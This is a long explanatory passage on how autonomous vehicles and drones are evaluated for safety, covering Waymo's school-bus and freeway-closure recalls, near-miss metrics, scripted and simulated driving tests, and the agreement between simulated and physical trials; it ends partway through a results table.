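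In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's recall fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. In one Austin case, a remote operator in Michigan assisted the car, which then passed a school bus whose stop arms were still out, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

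The fix may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the inquiry opened almost a year after the fix. For example, if 15 incidents had occurred before the fix and 25 after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 7.5 to about 2. The real totals and the number of buses the cars met are not public. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

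The same letter defines the conduct under investigation without mentioning harm. The definition covers passing a bus while it is preparing to load or unload passengers, while it is doing so, or while it is finishing, and passing a bus at any time when its stop arm is out. By that definition, even two incidents a month are failures, however much the rate has fallen.

### Closed lanes and police directions

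Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, covers six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five on the same day. In each, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Their software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

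Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

The new software did not prevent further closed-lane events. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from later recall documents that eight more occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic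 on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working. Incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, and the DMV took the new incidents as evidence that these steps had failed. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, which Potter reports means showing that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but stopped driverless freeway trips in every market. It continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

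On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, where the company reported no related collisions or injuries. It was still working on a remedy, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. The second concerns people directing traffic by hand and followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer or otherwise interfered. Waymo had finished updating the software for this on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

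Reports disagree about how many vehicles the November recalls cover. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026) repeats 3,871, the number in the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver. Rivers gives 4,488, which is the better figure because it comes from the November documents and includes the sixth generation. The school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the new school-bus inquiry covers 2,895.

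### Why no collision was needed

The DMV did not have to wait for someone to get hurt before acting, and the absence of collisions gave it little reason to wait. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in up to 24% of such entries. That bound is too low because it assumes the entries were independent, and three of the cars drove into the same closure. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so several can drive towards the same road crew when the software fails to recognise a closure.

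Waymo's overall record doesn't settle the question either. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes comes from surface streets, and a road worker behind a line of cones, unlike a driver at a city junction, relies on vehicles staying out of the coned-off area.

The school-bus cases show more clearly how a calculated limit and a traffic rule can conflict. Suppose a child could appear from behind the bus 4 metres ahead of a passing car and then stand still. With a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², a car travelling at 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) can stop in time, covering 2 metres while reacting and 2 metres while braking. By that calculation alone, a car could safely pass the bus at walking pace. The traffic rule forbids passing at any speed, so a child can cross without relying on each driver's estimate of what is hidden.

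Under the competent-driver standard, both the bus and the closure cases are plain failures if a careful driver would have seen the signals. Those who favor judging by the service record could treat them as warnings that call for a smaller operating area, which is roughly how Waymo responded when it restricted its freeway driving in April and May. But Waymo then widened the limit again after inadequate software changes. Requiring the fleet to drive a set number of supervised miles past closures first might have revealed the problem without putting an unsupervised car among workers.

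### Too close, or merely close?

Judging whether a drone passing 1.4 metres from a wall is safe is harder than judging whether a car has stayed inside a line of cones. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in about 5,000 simulated flights with PX4-Avoidance, open-source software that steers a drone around obstacles. They generated the flights with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters a test to make trouble more likely.

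In one drone study, researchers required the drone to avoid crashing and to keep a safe distance from obstacles, so that a sudden change such as a gust of wind would not push it into one. Earlier research had suggested a distance of 1.5 metres for a drone of that size. The researchers considered a fixed threshold too imprecise and labelled a subset of the flights by hand.

The study mainly examined decision uncertainty, defined as inconsistent or contradictory movement commands within a short time. For example, a drone might receive instructions to go left of an obstacle, then right, then left again. Across two datasets, 64–89% of unsafe states followed marked uncertainty of this kind, and the rest came without much warning. Only 50–74% of uncertain decisions led to an unsafe state.

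The team also built a detector from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal signals and reconstructs unusual ones poorly. The detector monitored only the commands sent to the drone. When it flagged a decision as uncertain, it was right 90–95% of the time, and it found 84–93% of the uncertain decisions. The first warning came on average 46 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle, when the drone was still about 3.6 metres away. The drone was probably hesitating for most of that time, since it took so long to cover so little ground.

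The detector was worse at predicting danger itself. At best, 74% of its warnings preceded an unsafe state, and it warned of 87% of the unsafe states. If an operator stopped the drone at every warning, at least a quarter of the stops would be unnecessary, and the operator would still miss some dangerous flights.

A fixed distance threshold would miss some unsafe flying. In four flights between two obstacles, the layouts differed only slightly in the position of the right-hand obstacle. In one flight, the drone wavered before it entered the gap but stayed more than 1.5 metres from both obstacles, so a fixed threshold would pass it just as it would pass a steady flight. In another, the drone wavered and then crashed. Khatiri and colleagues also found that repeating a simulation could turn a pass into a failure, so a clearance of 1.6 metres in a single run may be partly due to luck.

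Hand labels can take such things into account, but they are slow to produce, and two people may label the same flight differently. A regulator can't use them to check every flight in a large fleet. A workable compromise would be to keep a fixed threshold, repeat each test and measure how much the clearance varies. All the flights were simulated, so the percentages may not hold for a physical drone in real wind.

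### The argument for a wide definition

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for counting more than crashes as safety failures. He led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. The standard requires developers to write a safety case and keep checking its claims after the product is in use. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark on a driving test.

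The checks rely on safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For example, a developer might claim that its cars stay stopped for school buses in at least 9,999 of every 10,000 encounters. The indicator is the share of encounters in which a car drives on too early. If that share is clearly above one in 10,000, the claim is false, and the developer has to correct the car or the safety case even if no child was near the bus. Judging whether 19 passes are a high or low rate therefore requires the total number of encounters, which NHTSA requested.

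In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen go further and define a safe system as one shown to meet all its safety constraints. One constraint is a cap on the crash rate. Others can forbid negligent driving or prohibit a developer from shifting risk onto pedestrians, even if total deaths fall. Human drivers enforce many limits themselves, such as by pulling over when fog gets too thick, and a driverless car has to do the same. By this definition, Waymo's closed-lane entries are safety failures regardless of what they imply about future crashes.

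A wide definition also gives a much earlier warning than death rates can, since Waymo's closed-lane events came in clusters within weeks.

### The argument against it

Opponents reply that most near misses harm nobody, and that the count depends heavily on the threshold. Doubling the distance that counts as "too close" can multiply the number of failures even if the machine hasn't changed. Sensor error also makes the count less reliable, because an error of 20 centimetres matters little at 10 metres but a great deal at half a metre. If companies choose their own thresholds, a regulator can't compare their counts, and a company that looks harder for near misses will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look for them.

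Penalties for near misses can also make a machine too cautious. A delivery robot that stops whenever a person comes within 3 metres will score well on clearance but be useless on a busy pavement. Needless braking on a road increases the risk of a rear-end collision, and a driverless taxi that stops whenever its software's confidence is low may block an ambulance. The manhole cover test in Regulation 157 is partly meant to discourage such overreaction.

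Waymo's filings support the objection. Its cars passed school buses because engineers had tried to keep them from blocking the way. In some of the freeway cases, the car entered a construction zone because the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Adding to a list of failures to avoid can therefore create new dangers unless someone also ranks them. A competent driver knows that holding up a school bus for a few seconds matters less than a child in the road, but a developer has to build that ranking into the controller and test it.

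This is a good reason to rank failures, but not to count only crashes. The objection about noise applies much more to some rows of the table than to others. An investigator can usually establish from video whether a car passed a school bus's extended stop arm, and the rule exists to protect someone who may be out of sight. Breaking such a rule, or continuing to drive outside the declared conditions, should count as a failure even without proof that it predicts crashes. Small clearances and takeovers are better treated as indicators, because their value depends almost entirely on how well they predict crashes.

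### Do near misses predict crashes?

The best-known evidence comes from the 100-Car Study of human drivers, in which researchers fitted about a hundred cars in and around Washington, DC, with cameras and sensors for roughly a year. They recorded 761 near crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision, and fewer than a hundred crashes. In *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) found that the frequencies of near crashes and crashes were strongly related. Counting near crashes along with crashes gave more precise estimates of how much different factors raise a driver's risk, but the estimates tended to be too low.

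Most crashes in naturalistic driving studies are minor. In *Naturalistic Driving Events: No Harm, No Foul, No Validity* (2015), the traffic safety researcher Ronald Knipling argued that a mixture of hard braking and small bumps is a poor guide to crashes that cause serious injuries, because those tend to happen in different circumstances, such as at high speed. Near crashes may therefore help predict minor collisions but be of little use in predicting deaths.

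It is harder to apply either finding to a controller. The crash rate $c$ is the rate of close encounters $m$ multiplied by the share $q$ of them that end in a crash:

$$c = m \times q$$

Suppose controller A has 100 close encounters per million miles and the fraction that end in a crash, $q$, is one in 500, which gives 0.2 crashes per million miles. Controller B has only 40 close encounters per million miles, but its $q$ is one in 100, which gives 0.4 crashes. B therefore crashes twice as often as A despite having fewer than half as many close encounters. Human drivers are similar enough that $q$ is fairly stable within a group, but a software release can suddenly change a controller's $q$.

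Traffic researchers sometimes avoid assuming a fixed $q$ by using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to study how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer. In a simple version, if a fleet passes people 400 times with less than a metre to spare and 40 times with less than half a metre, the count falls tenfold for each half-metre. Extending the pattern to zero gives about four collisions. This works when a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss. But a car that consistently leaves plenty of room may still drive straight into a pedestrian it fails to detect, and the pattern would contain no sign of that risk. The unsafe drone flights that came without hesitation also show the risk of relying on one indicator.

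A convincing test would need a definition of a near miss that was set before anyone saw the crash data. Operators would then publish near misses, crashes and miles driven for each software release and type of road, and independent researchers would check whether releases or places with more near misses later had more crashes. The researchers would also need the number of encounters with pedestrians, closures and school buses, since a vehicle has fewer chances to fail in a quiet suburb than in a city centre.

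A large fleet could show within a few years whether near-miss measures predict injury crashes, but the measures could remain unproven for serious injuries and deaths, which matter most. Waymo has about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Researchers would need roughly 70 million miles on each of two releases to have an 80% chance of detecting that one halves this rate, at the usual 5% significance level. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths occur at about 0.01 per million miles, so detecting even a doubling would take about 2.4 billion miles on each release.

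## Whether passing scripted tests predicts behaviour in untested conditions

Regulators can't wait for billions of miles of driving before deciding where a car may go, so they rely heavily on tests. A test helps them only if a controller that passes it also works in conditions the test left out. Passing a test predicts this fairly well for human learners. Researchers have begun to check whether the same is true for machines by changing the conditions after a controller has learned to pass.

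### Changing one thing at a time

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests seven learned driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic. The first contains a situation that developers commonly train models on, such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a construction site. The second changes one feature, so that an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian, or the construction site has no warning sign. The table gives the models' success rates.

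| Driving model | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |

On average, the models lost 22.8% of their original success rate. Results on the familiar routes still identified the weak models, since the bottom three kept their places. They were much less useful for choosing among the top four, where SimLingo fell from second to fourth and TransFuser++ rose from third to first.

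Some individual changes had far larger effects. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road printed on it, the top four models went from near-perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, which has a lidar as well as a camera. PlanT 2.0 scored perfectly at some construction sites but scored zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones, which would not have been discovered with any script that included them. The models did better when they only had to brake for something unfamiliar ahead. In those tests, a combined score fell by about 7%.

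A rule-based program lost only 1.8% of its success rate, but the researchers had extended it to handle the new situations, so this is little evidence of how well rules generalise. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a separate benchmark with 28 kinds of events, in which a rule-based planner succeeded 81% of the time and the best of 20 learned models succeeded 62% of the time. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their percentages apply to real roads, since CARLA's images are only roughly realistic.

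### The J-turn

In a J-turn, a car accelerates backwards, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Engineers study it as a last resort when braking can no longer prevent a collision. In *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers*, Azdam, Doma and Moj Arab (2025) had language models write a schedule of steering and pedal commands and revise it after each simulated attempt. A simulated sedan ended within 10 degrees of a half-turn in 90.11% of trials, compared with 70.57% for a sports coupe, which is harder to control.

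Those trials all started from the same state on dry asphalt. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) retested the controller under conditions that had never been varied in its training. Arab worked on both studies, so this is partly a developer's retest of his own system.

In the new study, a trial passed only if it met two criteria, completion and recoverability. For completion, the car's heading had to change by between 170 and 190 degrees while the J-turn controller was active. For recoverability, the car had to be in a state from which normal driving could resume. Throughout the last half-second before the controller handed back control, it had to rotate at no more than 20 degrees per second and keep its sideslip, the angle between its heading and its direction of travel, within 15 degrees. The original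 score checked only the final heading, so it could count a car that was still sliding as a success.

The team then tried every combination of the values below, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 trials.

| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather, with tyre friction | Clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
| Wait between placing the car and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 or 6.5 s |
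| Reverse speed at which the car starts to spin | 6, 10, 14 or 18 m/s |
| Heading change at which it starts to counter-steer | 75, 90 or 105 degrees |
| Time of day | Day, night |
| Further driving after the manoeuvre | 0, 5 or 10 s |

The last two rows were checks on the set-up and made almost no difference. The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%), but in 20 of those it was still rotating or sliding at the end, leaving 195 accepted trials (16.9%). It turned too far in 271 trials and too little in 666, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees.

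The 16.9% is an average that gives equal weight to all twelve pairs of switching settings (the reverse speed and the counter-steering angle), including settings the developers did not choose. A developer would choose one pair, so the average isn't a field success rate. Six pairs never produced an accepted trial. With a reverse speed of 10 m/s, the acceptance rate was between 37.5% and 56.2%, depending on the angle.

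The half-second wait also lowers the average. No trial with that wait passed, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road. Without those trials, the best pair of settings succeeded in 54 of 72 cases, or 75%. Choosing the best pair after seeing the results overstates the controller's performance, but the figure suggests that much of the fall from 90% came from the switching settings and the artificial start.

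The effect of weather was less clear. The acceptance rate was slightly higher in rain (22.6%) than in clear weather (20.1%), despite the lower friction. In fog it was 4.9%, but the fog trials began with the car rolling at about 0.5 m/s, so it is unclear whether the fog or the rolling start caused the failures.

The evidence that the settings interact is stronger. Delaying the counter-steer helped at a reverse speed of 10 m/s but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6 m/s. An engineer who varied one setting at a time could easily have missed this.

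### A score that picked the wrong setting

The simulation software's own score was looser than the new criteria. It counted a run as a success if the total heading change, including any after the controller handed back control, was within 25 degrees of a half-turn and the simulator reported no collision. By this score, the best pair of settings was 18 m/s with 105 degrees, which succeeded 54.2% of the time. Under the new criteria, none of the 96 trials with that pair passed. The car had typically turned only 158 degrees when the controller handed back control, and it coasted through the rest of the turn.

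The looser score also rejected 115 trials that met both new criteria, 73 of them because the simulator had reported collisions while resetting the scene. The two scores disagreed on 191 of the 1,152 trials. Relaxing a criterion can therefore change which setting looks safest as well as the overall pass rate. An operating limit based on the looser score would have allowed a combination of speed and counter-steering angle at which the car never finished its turn under control. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a related problem in tests of driving and warehouse robots. If the score depends on reaching the goal, a robot that correctly stops in front of a gap too narrow to pass gets the same result as one that fails.

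### Two turns in a car park

A failed J-turn can roll a car over, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues used the simulation to choose the conditions for the real test. They fitted a Mini Cooper S with steering and pedal actuators and ran it twice in an open car park at a reverse speed of about 6 m/s, at which the simulation predicted that the car could complete the turn without nearing its physical limits. Both turns met the 10-degree tolerance, the second with less than a degree to spare. The table compares them with the average accepted simulated trial.

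| Measure | First run | Second run | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rotation rate | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak body roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

Heading and peak sideslip matched well, with a peak sideslip of 87.6 degrees on the real car and about 85 in simulation. The team attributes most of the difference in rotation rate to speed, since the simulated cars moved about twice as fast. Speed can't explain the force and roll figures. The simulated cars had between 3.5 and 11 times the sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of the roll, even though a real car leans more when it corners harder. The team suspects that the simulated suspension is too stiff. A limit based on simulated tyre forces or rollover risk would therefore be unreliable.

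The sideslip match is weaker evidence than it looks. The car had no sideslip sensor, so the team calculated the angle from the change in heading, assuming the direction of travel stayed nearly constant. This method gives a peak close to 90 degrees for any complete half-turn.

Two runs without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Success in this region was uncertain even in simulation, where the best counter-steering angle at 6 m/s passed only 43.8% of the time. Nobody drove the real car with settings that always failed in simulation, so the runs can't show whether those settings would also fail on the real car.

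### Scripts and traffic at Mcity

The J-turn trials contained no other road users. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues combine scripted tests with simulated traffic in a procedure for outside assessors who can't inspect a car's software. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), called the scripted half the Driver Licensing Test.

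Each script covers one competency, such as responding when another vehicle cuts in. The testers vary the gap and the difference in speed, calculate how hard the car would have to brake, and compare that with how hard people braked in recorded cut-ins. They leave out cases that are trivial or impossible and choose more of the difficult ones. They run every case three times, and the car fails the competency if it collides even once.

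If the car passes every case, the method certifies the competency at 95% confidence. That figure depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, where "similar" is defined more narrowly for harder cases. This assumption is a mathematical version of the disputed inference from tested to untested conditions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to Autoware, the open-source modular controller. In simulation it passed 6 of 14 competencies, including cut-ins, following another car and traffic lights. It failed the other 8, with collision rates from 2.6% of runs (turning left across traffic) to 79% (a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk). It had no collisions in 150 runs with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, so a tester who had scripted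 only that case would have passed a car that hit the pedestrian in most runs away from a crosswalk.

For the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a virtual copy of Mcity, with its roundabouts and signalled junctions, among simulated human drivers. The researchers gave those drivers lapses of attention and adjusted how often the lapses occurred until the mix of crashes resembled local records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data. The match results partly from the adjustment, so it doesn't independently confirm the model.

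### Importance sampling

If crashes occur three times per million miles, a simulator that reproduces ordinary driving would spend nearly all its time on uneventful miles. Importance sampling simulates dangerous events more often than they occur in ordinary driving, then weights the results to correct for the difference.

Suppose a driver cuts in without looking in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 encounters. A tester makes the careless cut-in happen in half of all encounters, so 1,000 encounters produce about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Because cut-ins are now 5,000 times too common, the tester counts each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. The 50 crashes add up to 0.01 per 1,000 encounters, or one per 100,000, which matches the true rate. In ordinary traffic, the tester would need about 100 times as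 many encounters to expect even one crash.

In general, if an encounter $x_i$ has probability $P(x_i)$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the test, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the encounter ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. In the Mcity test, the software picks the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest danger at each moment and makes its risky moves more likely, while the others drive normally.

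The correction is only as accurate as $P$. If careless cut-ins are twice as common as the tester believes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. An event missing from the traffic model, such as a mattress falling off a van, never occurs in the test, however many laps the car drives.

### What the traffic test added

Autoware crashed $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ times per mile, or about once every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. Under-reporting can't plausibly explain a difference that large, although official records probably miss many minor bumps between human drivers.

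The traffic test also exposed a fault that a script would probably have missed. As Autoware drove round a small roundabout, another car entered and moved slightly into its path. Autoware planned a new route to keep its distance, and an error in that step left it stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Even a script that reproduced the position might have recorded a pass, because Mcity's scripts end once a collision is no longer possible. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

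The two other examples are weaker evidence against scripted tests. In one, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and did not yield to cars that pushed in, so it hit them, but the scripted test of vehicles merging into a roundabout had already produced collisions in 46% of runs. In the other, Autoware stopped at a green light for a car facing a red one, a limitation its manual already listed.

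In both tests, the researchers bypassed perception by giving Autoware the exact position of every object, so its crash rate reflects only its planning and driving. They did the same when they ran the software in a real Lincoln on the track among virtual vehicles, and saw similar crashes. These results don't show whether Autoware would have recognised a toppled scooter.

A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software, and relying on its own sensors, passed all ten test cases on the Mcity track. In five cases a dummy car turned left across its path, and in the other five a dummy child crossed away from a crosswalk. These are two of the competencies that Autoware had failed in simulation, so the result is encouraging, but ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% even in those two kinds of encounter. The car drove at about 20 mph with nothing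 else on the road but the dummies. Liu and colleagues present the ten cases as a demonstration of the method and don't draw a general conclusion about Tesla's system.

### Searching for layouts that break a controller

Testers can also look for failures deliberately. In search-based testing, an algorithm proposes a test, measures how close the machine came to failing and uses the result to propose a harder one. The software-testing conference ICST and a partner workshop run an annual competition of this kind for drones. Entrants write programs that test PX4-Avoidance, the obstacle-avoidance software from the drone study described earlier, by placing box-shaped obstacles in a 70 by 40 metre area. A test counts as dangerous if the drone passes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

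*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the method that won the 2025 competition. It places one obstacle across the drone's path, with one-third of its length on one side and two-thirds on the other, so that the drone will go around the shorter side. A second obstacle, close by and at right angles to the first, then forces the drone into a tight S-bend. The method first discards unpromising layouts in a simplified simulator that is about ten times faster than the full one.

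*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) replaces the simplified simulator with a neural network that predicts the drone's clearance from the layout. The network was trained on 2,716 simulated flights through semi-random layouts along one straight path. About 10% of those layouts were dangerous, compared with 42% of the simulations in the new method's budget, though the two sets used different flight paths. The table compares the method with three 2026 competition entries, using scores that Shrinah and colleagues recalculated from public data. The two variety columns average the competition's measures over three missions.

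| Test generator | Overall rank value (lower is better) | Confirmed dangerous tests | Variety of layouts | Variety of flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 5.50 | 43 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 6.50 | 58 | 29.6 | 2.2 |
| TLQD | 8.25 | 21 | 10.4 | 25.8 |
| Surrealist | 9.75 | 21 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Intelligent-UAV-Gen ranked first despite having fewer dangerous tests, because the scoring also rewards closer passes, fewer obstacles and shorter flights. The last two columns matter more for finding unknown faults. Shrinah and colleagues' method produced by far the most varied layouts, but the drone flew through them in much the same way, so its 58 dangerous tests may reveal only a few distinct weaknesses. TLQD confirmed far fewer dangerous tests, but its flights varied about twelve times as much.

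The neural network was also less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Its typical error was 0.5 metres on flights like those in its training data and between 0.7 and 1.5 metres on the competition's missions. It performed worst on the two missions that crossed the obstacle area more than once, which its single training path never did.

The algorithm looks for bad layouts without tracking how common they are, so its 42% hit rate isn't the share of flights on which the drone gets too close. The search can show that a dangerous layout exists but not how often a drone will meet one. Importance sampling can estimate that frequency, but it searches less freely because it has to account for how likely each layout is. The drone search also varies only boxes, so it can't find a failure caused by a bare branch or a power line.

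### The case for keeping scripts

Supporters of scripted tests can accept most of this and still argue that scripts catch basic incompetence with little testing. The Mcity results support this argument. Testing the 14 competencies took 783 short cases, and the car failed more than half of the competencies. The traffic test needed 936 hours of simulation to produce much the same result. Developers can also repeat a script after every software change and see exactly what went wrong.

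Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that testing ordinary situations thoroughly is worthwhile, though the figure partly reflects how much driving is ordinary.

The argument convincingly supports using scripted tests as a first filter. One reproducible collision with a pedestrian in plain view is enough to keep a controller off city streets, however many other tests it passes. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because the controller may have learned a shortcut such as "change lanes for cones". Regulators mostly have to decide about controllers that have already passed, and the reordering of the top four in *Fail2Drive* suggests that scripted tests are least informative for those controllers.

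### Two kinds of coverage

Testers often respond to doubts about scripted tests by reporting how much the tests covered. Chandra Shekar and colleagues used the Scenario Coverage Index, which is calculated from the share of each variable's values that were tried at least once. No variable in the J-turn grid has more than four values, so four well-chosen trials out of 1,152 would be enough for a perfect score.

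They also tried a more demanding measure, the share of the boundary between passing and failing conditions that the tests located. Their search started with the extreme values of each setting, halved the distance between passes and failures, and then explored the area around every pass. It used 631 trials, scored a perfect 1 on the index and found 92.8% of the boundary. It missed 14 accepted trials, all in two pairs of settings where the car rarely succeeded. The team could calculate the 92.8% only because they had already run the whole grid, which a tester who needs the search to save trials won't have done.

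Both measures describe how well the tests cover the values of parameters the testers thought of varying, but not whether they cover conditions nobody thought of. The J-turn grid, for example, has three levels of friction, each applying to the whole road. Adding a hundred more would fill the gaps between those levels but still wouldn't test a patch of wet leaves under two of the four wheels.

Testers can estimate how often a machine will meet kinds of situation missing from their list if they first observe the place where it will work. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters recorded. If 10,000 recorded encounters include 20 such kinds, about 0.2% of future encounters will be of a kind not yet on the list. The estimate depends on how finely the observers divide situations into kinds, and it doesn't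 measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

To settle whether passing scripted tests predicts safe behaviour in untested conditions, researchers would need to experiment on controllers that have all passed the same scripts. After the developers froze the software, an independent team would choose conditions from a place the developers had never seen, run every controller in them, and check whether those that passed the scripts by wider margins failed less often. The team would need about 2,300 encounters per controller to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one at the usual 5% significance level. A small fleet of delivery robots could complete that many. The team would have to keep the conditions secret until the end and choose new ones for the next round, because developers could train on any that became public.

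## Whether simulated and physical trials agree on which runs fail

Nearly all the failures in *Fail2Drive*, the J-turn grid and the drone competition happened in simulators. These failures can help set an operating limit only if the same runs would fail on a real machine and the runs that passed would also pass on one. Researchers have often measured how closely simulated images, speeds and paths resemble real ones, but they have much less evidence on whether the same runs pass and fail in both settings.

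Overall agreement is a poor guide, because most runs pass. Suppose testers carry out 1,000 paired trials with these results:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation passes | 970 | 15 |
| Simulation fails | 10 | 5 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 975 of 1,000 pairs, or 97.5%. Yet the simulator missed 15 of the 20 real failures, and 10 of the 15 failures it reported were false alarms. A program that always reported a pass would have matched the real car's result in 980 pairs. Two more useful measures are the share of simulated passes that fail in reality (here 1.5%) and the share of real failures that the simulator misses (here 75%).

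Single pairs also mislead when the machine is erratic. If the real car fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs and the simulated one in a fraction $q$, one run of each will agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

When $p$ is one half, this equals one half whatever $q$ is. A perfect simulator would then score the same as one that never reports a failure. Testers therefore have to repeat both the simulated and the physical runs and compare their failure rates.

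### A small car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi and colleagues did this in 2025 with their small indoor car and two controllers. The modular controller located obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. The end-to-end controller was a Dave-2 network that the team had trained on 50 real laps of the first room to drive from camera images. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

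The easier course in the first room had two obstacles on straight stretches, where the car had time to react. The harder course had one obstacle on a bend and the other just after it. The second room had a busier background, a different floor colour and narrower lane markings. In the first room, the team drove each course in reality until they had at least five runs and four successes, then ran it the same number of times in each of the other set-ups. In the second room, they did three runs of each kind, without vehicle-in-the-loop. The table gives the number of failed runs.

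| Controller and course | Real | Simulated | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, easier course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, easier course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
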